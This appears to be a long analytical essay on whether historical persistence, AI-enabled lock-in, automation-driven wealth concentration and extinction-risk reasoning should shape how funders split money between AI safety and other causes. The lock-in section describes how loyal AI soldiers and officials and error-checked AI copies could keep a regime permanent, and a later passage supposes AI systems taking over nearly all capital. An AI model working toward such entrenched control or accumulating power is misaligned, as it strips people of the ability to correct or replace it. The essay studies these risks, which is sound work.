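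Many economic historians who study persistence find that places differ today because of what happened there centuries ago, and their statistics often look overwhelming. *Understanding persistence* (2020), a set of slides by the economist Morgan Kelly, covers 25 studies from leading journals. In six of them, the reported odds of such a strong result arising by chance are about one in ten million or less.

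Kelly thinks many of these results are too strong to be credible, because neighbouring places resemble each other. Suppose a country's northern districts had more monasteries in 1300 and are richer today. Anything else that varies from north to south, such as soil or distance from a port, could explain both facts. Two hundred neighbouring districts may also contain only as much independent information as a dozen scattered ones, in which case a standard test greatly overstates how certain the result is.

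In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applies three basic checks for such geographical trends. The effects typically shrink by more than half, and most of the well-known results are no longer statistically significant. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Kelly ran regressions on pure spatial noise, where there was no real relationship to find. Even modest similarity between neighbours made the reported significance wrong by several orders of magnitude. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024), Conley and Kelly attribute the problem to the same geographical patterns and propose a new regression method.

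A result that loses statistical significance does not prove that the effect is absent, and some places are surely still affected by their distant past. But even flawless persistence studies would be a poor guide to the cancelling rate, because researchers tend to study events they suspect still matter. A better method would be to list many reforms from one period without knowing which ones lasted, then count how many still make a difference. If 5 out of 100 reforms from 1500 still made a difference in 2000, the cancelling rate would be about 0.6 percent a year. Historians would also have to judge which reforms would have happened later anyway.

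Rates as low as those in Tarsney's model would be very hard to confirm. If one institution has lasted 500 years, the annual cancelling rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent. Ruling out rates above 0.01 percent would take about 60 independent institutions that had all lasted 500 years.

### Whether AI could make institutions permanent

History may also be a poor guide to a world with advanced AI. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI that could do every task as well and as cheaply as a person would make it feasible to preserve institutions and values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

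Past regimes ended because of foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technology or rebellion. AI could remove each of these causes. AI systems do not age, and a government whose soldiers and officials were loyal machines would not need its people's support. If it also dominated the world, no foreign power could invade, and no rival could use a new technology to overtake it.

An institution could use digital copies to preserve its goals with almost no errors. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of damage, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. AI systems might still change their values as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could consult freshly restored versions of the original systems before important decisions, or stop technological progress altogether.

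Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such permanence is feasible. It would require a way to make AI reliably pursue chosen goals, which does not yet exist, and an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power. They accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its own founders could not change. But they add that if the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is 63 percent.

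In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could be the most important ever, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it cannot rule out every source of drift in AI systems' values. It also acknowledges that people might converge on similar values after enough reflection, in which case an early push towards those values would make no lasting difference.

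Even a modest chance of lock-in matters more than the historical cancelling rate. Suppose institutions have a 5 percent chance of becoming fixed for a million years, starting 50 years from now, and the cancelling rate until then is 1 percent a year. A reform made today has a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years, so lock-in adds about 30,000 years of expected benefit (0.05 × 0.61 × 1,000,000). Without lock-in, the reform's expected benefit would be 100 years. This assumes that the world locks in the institutions it already has. If its leaders designed new ones, today's reform would matter after lock-in only if it influenced the new design.

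### Whether early wealth shares would last

An advantage in wealth might last without anyone planning it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that once machines can replace labour throughout the economy, the people who are richest then, or their heirs, could eventually own almost everything.

Today, inequality from accumulated capital tends to correct itself. When the rich buy more machines, they need workers to run them, so wages rise and the return on machines falls. People who start with nothing can save from their wages, and poor countries can catch up by giving their workers better equipment. Full automation would end both ways of catching up, because machines would no longer need workers.

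Suppose one family owns ten times as much as another in a fully automated economy, and both reinvest all their income. If both earn the same return, the ratio stays at ten forever. If the richer family earns 11 percent and the poorer one 10 percent, the ratio doubles about every 77 years. Trammell and Patel expect a gap of this kind, because the rich tend to save more and can invest in private companies that small investors cannot buy into. Private firms' share of US corporate capital was 8 percent in 2000 and later rose to 19 percent.

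In Tarsney's terms, the cancelling events for a fortune are wars, expropriation, taxes and spending by heirs. Trusts that restrict heirs would make the last of these rarer. Trammell and Patel think only a worldwide progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Such a tax would no longer discourage people from working, but it would have to be worldwide because owners could easily move robot factories to a country without it.

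Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share of income falls to zero only in extreme cases, where either machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital keeps growing without its return ever falling too low to attract savings. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If savers require a 5 percent annual return and a chip loses 30 percent of its value each year, the chip has to earn about 35 percent of its value a year. Capital's share might then stop rising at 60 or 70 percent, and newcomers could still build fortunes from wages.

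People may also keep paying for things only humans can provide, such as live concerts. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, gives an example in which people at first value machine-made goods ten times as much as human services, but tire of both as they consume more. With one unit of each per person, workers receive 9 percent of spending. Their share rises to 52 percent with five units of machine-made goods and 99 percent with ten. Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because other things, including land, will stay scarce and some people will never have enough of what machines provide, such as extra years of life. A concert also takes time that people could spend on much better machine-made entertainment.

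A more basic objection is that today's owners may not keep their property. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz points out that the argument assumes property rights will last indefinitely and humans will remain the main owners of capital. A commenter on the original essay expects AI systems to end up with nearly all capital because they would know more about new investments. In that case, early wealth shares would be worth little to the owners' heirs, although the transfer of power to AI could last.

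### When later risk stays high

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the more dangerous the future is, the weaker the case for preventing extinction now. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Humanity can expect four more centuries' worth of value if that risk is 20 percent per century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

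Suppose people could halve this century's risk without changing the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20 percent per century, this raises the chance of surviving this century by 10 percentage points. Surviving is worth five centuries, this one and four more on average, so the gain is half a century. If the risk is 2 percent per century, the chance of survival rises by only 1 point, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth the same at any level of risk, and removing it completely is worth only one century.

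Thorstad finds that larger future populations make reducing risk extremely valuable only if risk is low. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when risk is 20 percent per century, but about 50,000 times when it is 0.2 percent. Even cutting risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value if risk is 20 percent and every century has the same value.

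The best way out, in Thorstad's view, is to assume that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a very low level. The table shows what cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth this century is worth if the risk later falls to 0.1 percent per century:

| How long the risk stays at 20% per century | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| This century only | 20 |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
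| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| For ever | 0.1 |

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies buy more safety, gives one reason to expect risk to fall. But Tarsney notes that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of today's worst risks, so new risks may replace today's. Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids, but much less from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

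*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, argues that humanity's long-term survival need not be improbable. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. It also argues that even a constant extinction risk may be far below the 0.1 percent a year used by the economist Nicholas Stern, because Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 percent, humanity can expect to last 5,500 years on average. A known constant risk of about 0.018 percent a year, much closer to the lower figure, would give the same average.

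A funder therefore doesn't have to be confident that the time of perils is real. If there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.1 percent after this century, and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent for ever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 2.1 centuries. That is about twenty times what the cut would be worth if the risk were certain never to fall. Most funders would take a 10 percent chance seriously, unlike the chances in Tarsney's calculation.

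Preventing extinction can be very valuable even if the risk never falls. This is consistent with Jones's case for safety spending, which leaves out benefits to future generations. Ten more years for 8 billion people is 80 billion years of life, which would cost $8 trillion at the $100 per year of Tarsney's health programme. Thorstad's argument implies that safety work is not astronomically important, but how it compares with other causes still depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

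## A funder's choice between AI and other causes

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has to weigh AI safety against other causes because it also funds malaria prevention and better treatment of farm animals. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes its traditional rule in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) as moving money between funds until the last dollar given to each does about as much good. In practice, Coefficient Giving applies this rule within causes and only sometimes between them.

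### Why Coefficient Giving is spending more on AI

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports how fast its spending on these two causes has grown:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

The funder's reasons are mostly about what AI can do. Berger, who was initially sceptical of this work, writes that people who expected advanced AI soon have predicted much better than he has. He cites Epoch AI's index of capabilities and METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. The head of AI and biosecurity grants adds the rise of AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI. Revenue is the only economic statistic among these reasons, and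 it was a good choice because McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters found AI revenue fairly informative about extinction.

Neither document cites a forecast of GDP growth as a reason, which is defensible for a funder concerned with extinction. A more serious gap is that neither estimates how much a dollar of spending would reduce the risk, which is also missing from Jones's calculation.

Knowing exactly when transformative AI will arrive might change few of Coefficient Giving's grants. The funder thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if transformation is far off, though one team plans specifically for transformation within a few years. Staff time is the main limit on its giving. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. It also approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, partly for new work on the economics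 of AI. An initial $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety took 12 days from first conversation to approval. Research that takes a year is too slow to inform a decision like that, but it could inform the budget the grant comes from.

### Health grants for a transformed world

Coefficient Giving has also begun to ask what AI means for its other causes. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, which Mousa (2026) announced on a forum in June, is a request for proposals with a budget of $10 million to $30 million. It starts from the observation that health funders have mostly assumed the future will resemble the past, and describes several ways in which it might not:

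- AI discovers treatments so quickly that clinical trials, regulators and delivery become the bottlenecks. Trial sites in poor countries take years to build, so funders would have to start early.
- Explosive growth makes it affordable to end poverty, and the remaining problem is how to distribute the money.
- AI takes over call-centre and software work, so poorer countries lose both a route to growth and the taxes that pay for health care.

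The suggested projects range from a short report on which stages of drug development AI would speed up to a team that helps a government redesign its cash payments. The request excludes projects that only use AI as a tool in ordinary health programmes, and leaves catastrophes to the AI fund. It also says that research without a clear path to impact is very unlikely to be funded. A good path would be a particular decision-maker who is likely to use the answer, so this condition is close to requiring that the research have value of information.

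Coefficient Giving attaches no probabilities to these futures and expects to make different bets on different ones. Applications closed on 21 August 2026, and Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a list of awards. Even the full $30 million would be only 3 percent of what it committed this year to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

### The argument for planning now

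*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) argues that funders outside AI should account for AGI timelines much more than they do. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, sees at least a 50 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in the next one to six years, and elsewhere in the post uses a range of 25 to 60 percent within five years. He wrote the post quickly and is about 70 percent confident that some version of its thesis is true.

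Conrad's precedent is the 2024 US election. Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning, yet most global health funders had not prepared for the foreign aid cuts that followed. In Conrad's field, AI might soon solve the scientific problems of growing meat from cells. Regulatory approval would then be the main obstacle, so a grant for policy work may be better than one for a laboratory.

Conrad also thinks that almost every field has neglected projects that could be worth 10 to 100 times a funder's usual standard if AI arrives soon. A project worth ten times the standard in that case and nothing otherwise would deserve funding if the probability of AI arriving soon were above 10 percent, and Conrad's whole range is above that. So his argument depends much less on his timelines than on whether such projects exist, and he offers little evidence that they do.

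A commenter found it strange to expect transformative AI so soon without considering moving to AI work altogether. Conrad agreed that people should consider it, but thought most grantmakers are more useful in the field they know. Another commenter preferred projects that are valuable whether transformative AI comes early or late, and warned against overreacting to uncertain evidence.

### A quick programme and a slow one

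How soon AI arrives can matter a great deal when a foundation chooses between programmes that pay off at different times. Suppose a quick programme yields 10 units of benefit a year for three years, starting now, and a slow programme yields 6 units a year for twenty years, starting in year five. Each year, AI has a fixed chance of making both programmes permanently irrelevant.

If that chance is 10 percent, the quick programme's expected yield is 10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 27 units. The slow programme has a 59 percent chance of still being relevant when it starts (0.9^5), and its expected yield over twenty years is about 31 units.

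| Yearly chance that AI makes the programmes irrelevant | Quick programme | Slow programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 120 |
| 5% | 29 | 60 |
| 10% | 27 | 31 |
| 20% | 24 | 10 |

The ranking of the two programmes reverses when the annual chance of transformative AI is about 11 percent. A 50 percent chance within six years works out at 10.9 percent a year, almost exactly at that threshold. Conrad's wider range is equivalent to 6 to 17 percent a year, so better evidence about timelines could change the funder's decision.

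A foundation that is unsure of the yearly chance should average the yields at each possible chance rather than use the yield at the average chance, as with Tarsney's cancelling rate. If 5 and 20 percent are equally likely, the slow programme yields about 35 units on average and the quick one 26, even though the quick one yields more at the average chance of 12.5 percent.

The comparison also rests on a strong assumption that AI would make both programmes irrelevant. If both kept 15 percent of their yield after AI arrived, the slow one would be slightly better even with a 20 percent chance of AI arriving each year. AI could also raise a programme's value. For example, a network of trial sites would be worth more if AI produced many new drugs to test. If AI were equally likely to double a programme's yield or end it, the expected yields would be the same as without AI, 120 units for the slow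 programme and 30 for the other. The foundation therefore needs to know what AI would do to each programme as well as when it will arrive.

### What charity evaluators assume

GiveWell has included a small allowance for disruption of this kind in its estimates. It has discounted future income gains by 4 percent a year, of which 1.4 percentage points are for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major economic change prevents the expected benefits. A rate of 1.4 percent a year implies only a 7 percent chance of any such event within five years.

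The forum post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that GiveWell's discount rate is too low. It takes two forecasts from 2022, one giving a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040 and the other by 2059, and converts them into yearly chances of 3.8 and 1.9 percent. Raising the total discount rate to 7 percent would reduce the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45 percent, and raising it to 5 percent would reduce it by 19 percent. Deworming is especially sensitive to the discount rate because its main benefit is higher earnings once the treated children grow up.

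Commenters pointed out that AI might take years to affect the poorest countries. They also noted that a child saved today might live longer and better because of AI, so for life-saving programmes only the chance of a catastrophe should count against the benefit. These are good reasons not to apply the same AI discount to every charity.

Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively recommends keeping the 1.4 percent because it is roughly in line with other estimates. In *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026), an anonymous evaluator considers a total rate of either 4.0 or 4.3 percent reasonable, but adds that the right rate probably differs between regions by more than 0.3 percentage points.

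GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell lowered its threshold this year from 8 to 6 times its benchmark because it expects more money. The post does not discuss how AI might change what GiveWell's programmes achieve. GiveWell does use AI to check its research. Its *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes one of the useful criticisms an AI made, which was that floods can make water too cloudy for chlorine to work well.

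Rethink Priorities (2026) explicitly includes AI in the model behind its new Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Under a moral and empirical outlook in which a near-term AI catastrophe has a probability of X percent, the model cuts the score of every fund outside AI by X percent. The modellers chose a discount of 40 percent after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. At that discount, a health fund must be 1.67 times as cost-effective as an AI fund to get the same score. Because the same cut applies to quick and slow health programmes, it cannot change how they rank against each other.

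A commenter worried that the research team's background leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks, and that this could influence the model's many subjective choices. Rethink Priorities' chief executive disputed that description of the team and said the assumptions are public, so critics can challenge particular numbers. The 40 percent figure is a good one to challenge first.

### Spending now or later

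A funder can also invest its money and give later. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who differ in patience, or how much they value later benefits relative to earlier ones. In the simplest cases, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later. In a version about philanthropy, patient funders often invest everything they have for long periods. Others are already paying for today's programmes, and the invested money grows in the meantime. At a return of 5 percent a year, $1 million becomes $11.5 million in fifty years.

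The case for waiting to give is weaker if transformative AI could make the money useless. If investments return 5 percent a year and the cost of doing good stays constant, waiting a year loses value on average once the yearly chance of the money becoming useless exceeds 4.8 percent. A 50 percent chance within six years is equivalent to about 11 percent a year, more than twice that threshold. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* also acknowledges that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

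In two models of AI safety funding, spending early makes it more likely that research is ready in time, while investing the money can pay for more research later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends spending nothing on research while advanced AI is very unlikely within a decade, and about 3 percent of capital a year once its median arrival date is within a few decades. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively recommend spending at least 5 percent a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimate that actual spending at the time was no more than 3 percent.

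In Cook and Corlouer's results, spending peaks after the most likely date for advanced AI. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they thought it might count against the model. A late peak can make sense if the field's capacity is still growing faster than the chance of AI arriving is falling, but a funder who relies on that growth could easily save too much.

Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend its health money faster, mainly because it expects much more philanthropic money to become available soon. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) argues that later donors will then pay for many of the best programmes, so a dollar does more good now. A secondary reason is that transformative AI, if it goes safely, could make the world so rich that it needs less aid. Coefficient Giving raised the allocation from $175 million to $1 billion and doubled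 the most it will pay for a year of healthy life to about $100.

The money Coefficient Giving expects depends on volatile assets. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) suggests that the AI boom could lead to $50 billion to $100 billion a year in giving. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving accepts that the expected money might not come, but thinks it is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* objects that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell now depend on the same volatile source of wealth. A fall in AI companies' share prices could therefore disrupt malaria programmes as well as AI safety budgets.

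### Questions that can wait

Funders can postpone research as well as spending. Some AI strategy researchers argue that every question that can wait should be left to later researchers, who will have AI to help them. They guess that AI will multiply the capacity for such research a hundredfold in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. Work done today would then add very little, unless it informs a decision made before that point or makes AI better at research. On this view, people should now study which political checks and balances AI will weaken first, and leave the question of how to divide up other galaxies until later.

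Critics accept the principle but think it should rarely rule out a question. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do the work in time, today's work loses about half its value. One topic is often more than twice as important as another, so it may still deserve attention first. If each doubling of effort on a question adds the same benefit, a question with a 50 percent chance of being answered later should get half as much work as an equally important one that cannot wait. If the chance is 90 percent, it should get a tenth as much. The two sides disagree about how often anyone could be 90 percent sure.

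Some work also takes years however clever the researchers are. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China. Setting up trial sites in poor countries is similarly slow, so a health funder could leave the detailed rules for AI-designed drugs until later but would need to start early on the clinics that will test them.

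### Which questions donors want answered

A forum exercise asked people to imagine receiving $20 million at the start of 2026, all of which they had to give away but whenever they chose, and to name the questions they would want answered first. One respondent asked whether a future in which AI goes well for humans would also go well for animals, and exactly how much money and staff each cause already has. The exercise also included two older disputes, about the moral weight of animals and about whether anyone can predict the far future. Rethink Priorities lists further questions that any comparison of causes has to answer.

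| Question | Kind | What could help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much money and staff does each cause have? | Economic | Counting them |
| How fast do returns fall as a programme grows? | Economic | Programme data |
| Can anyone predict effects on the far future? | Partly economic | Studies of persistence |
| If AI goes well for people, will it go well for animals? | Forecast and moral | Evidence about AI and farming, and a view of what "well" means |
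| How much does an animal's suffering count? | Moral | Philosophical argument |
| Do later benefits count for less than earlier ones? | Mostly moral | Philosophical argument |

Answers to the economic questions help little when a donor's choice depends on a moral question. Suppose $1,000 buys either ten years of healthy human life or relief for 500 hens for a year. The two are equally good if relieving one hen for a year is worth one-fiftieth of a healthy human year. A donor who values that relief at one-twentieth of a healthy year should help the hens, and one who values it at one five-hundredth should pay for health care. Neither choice would change if $1,000 helped half or twice as many hens.
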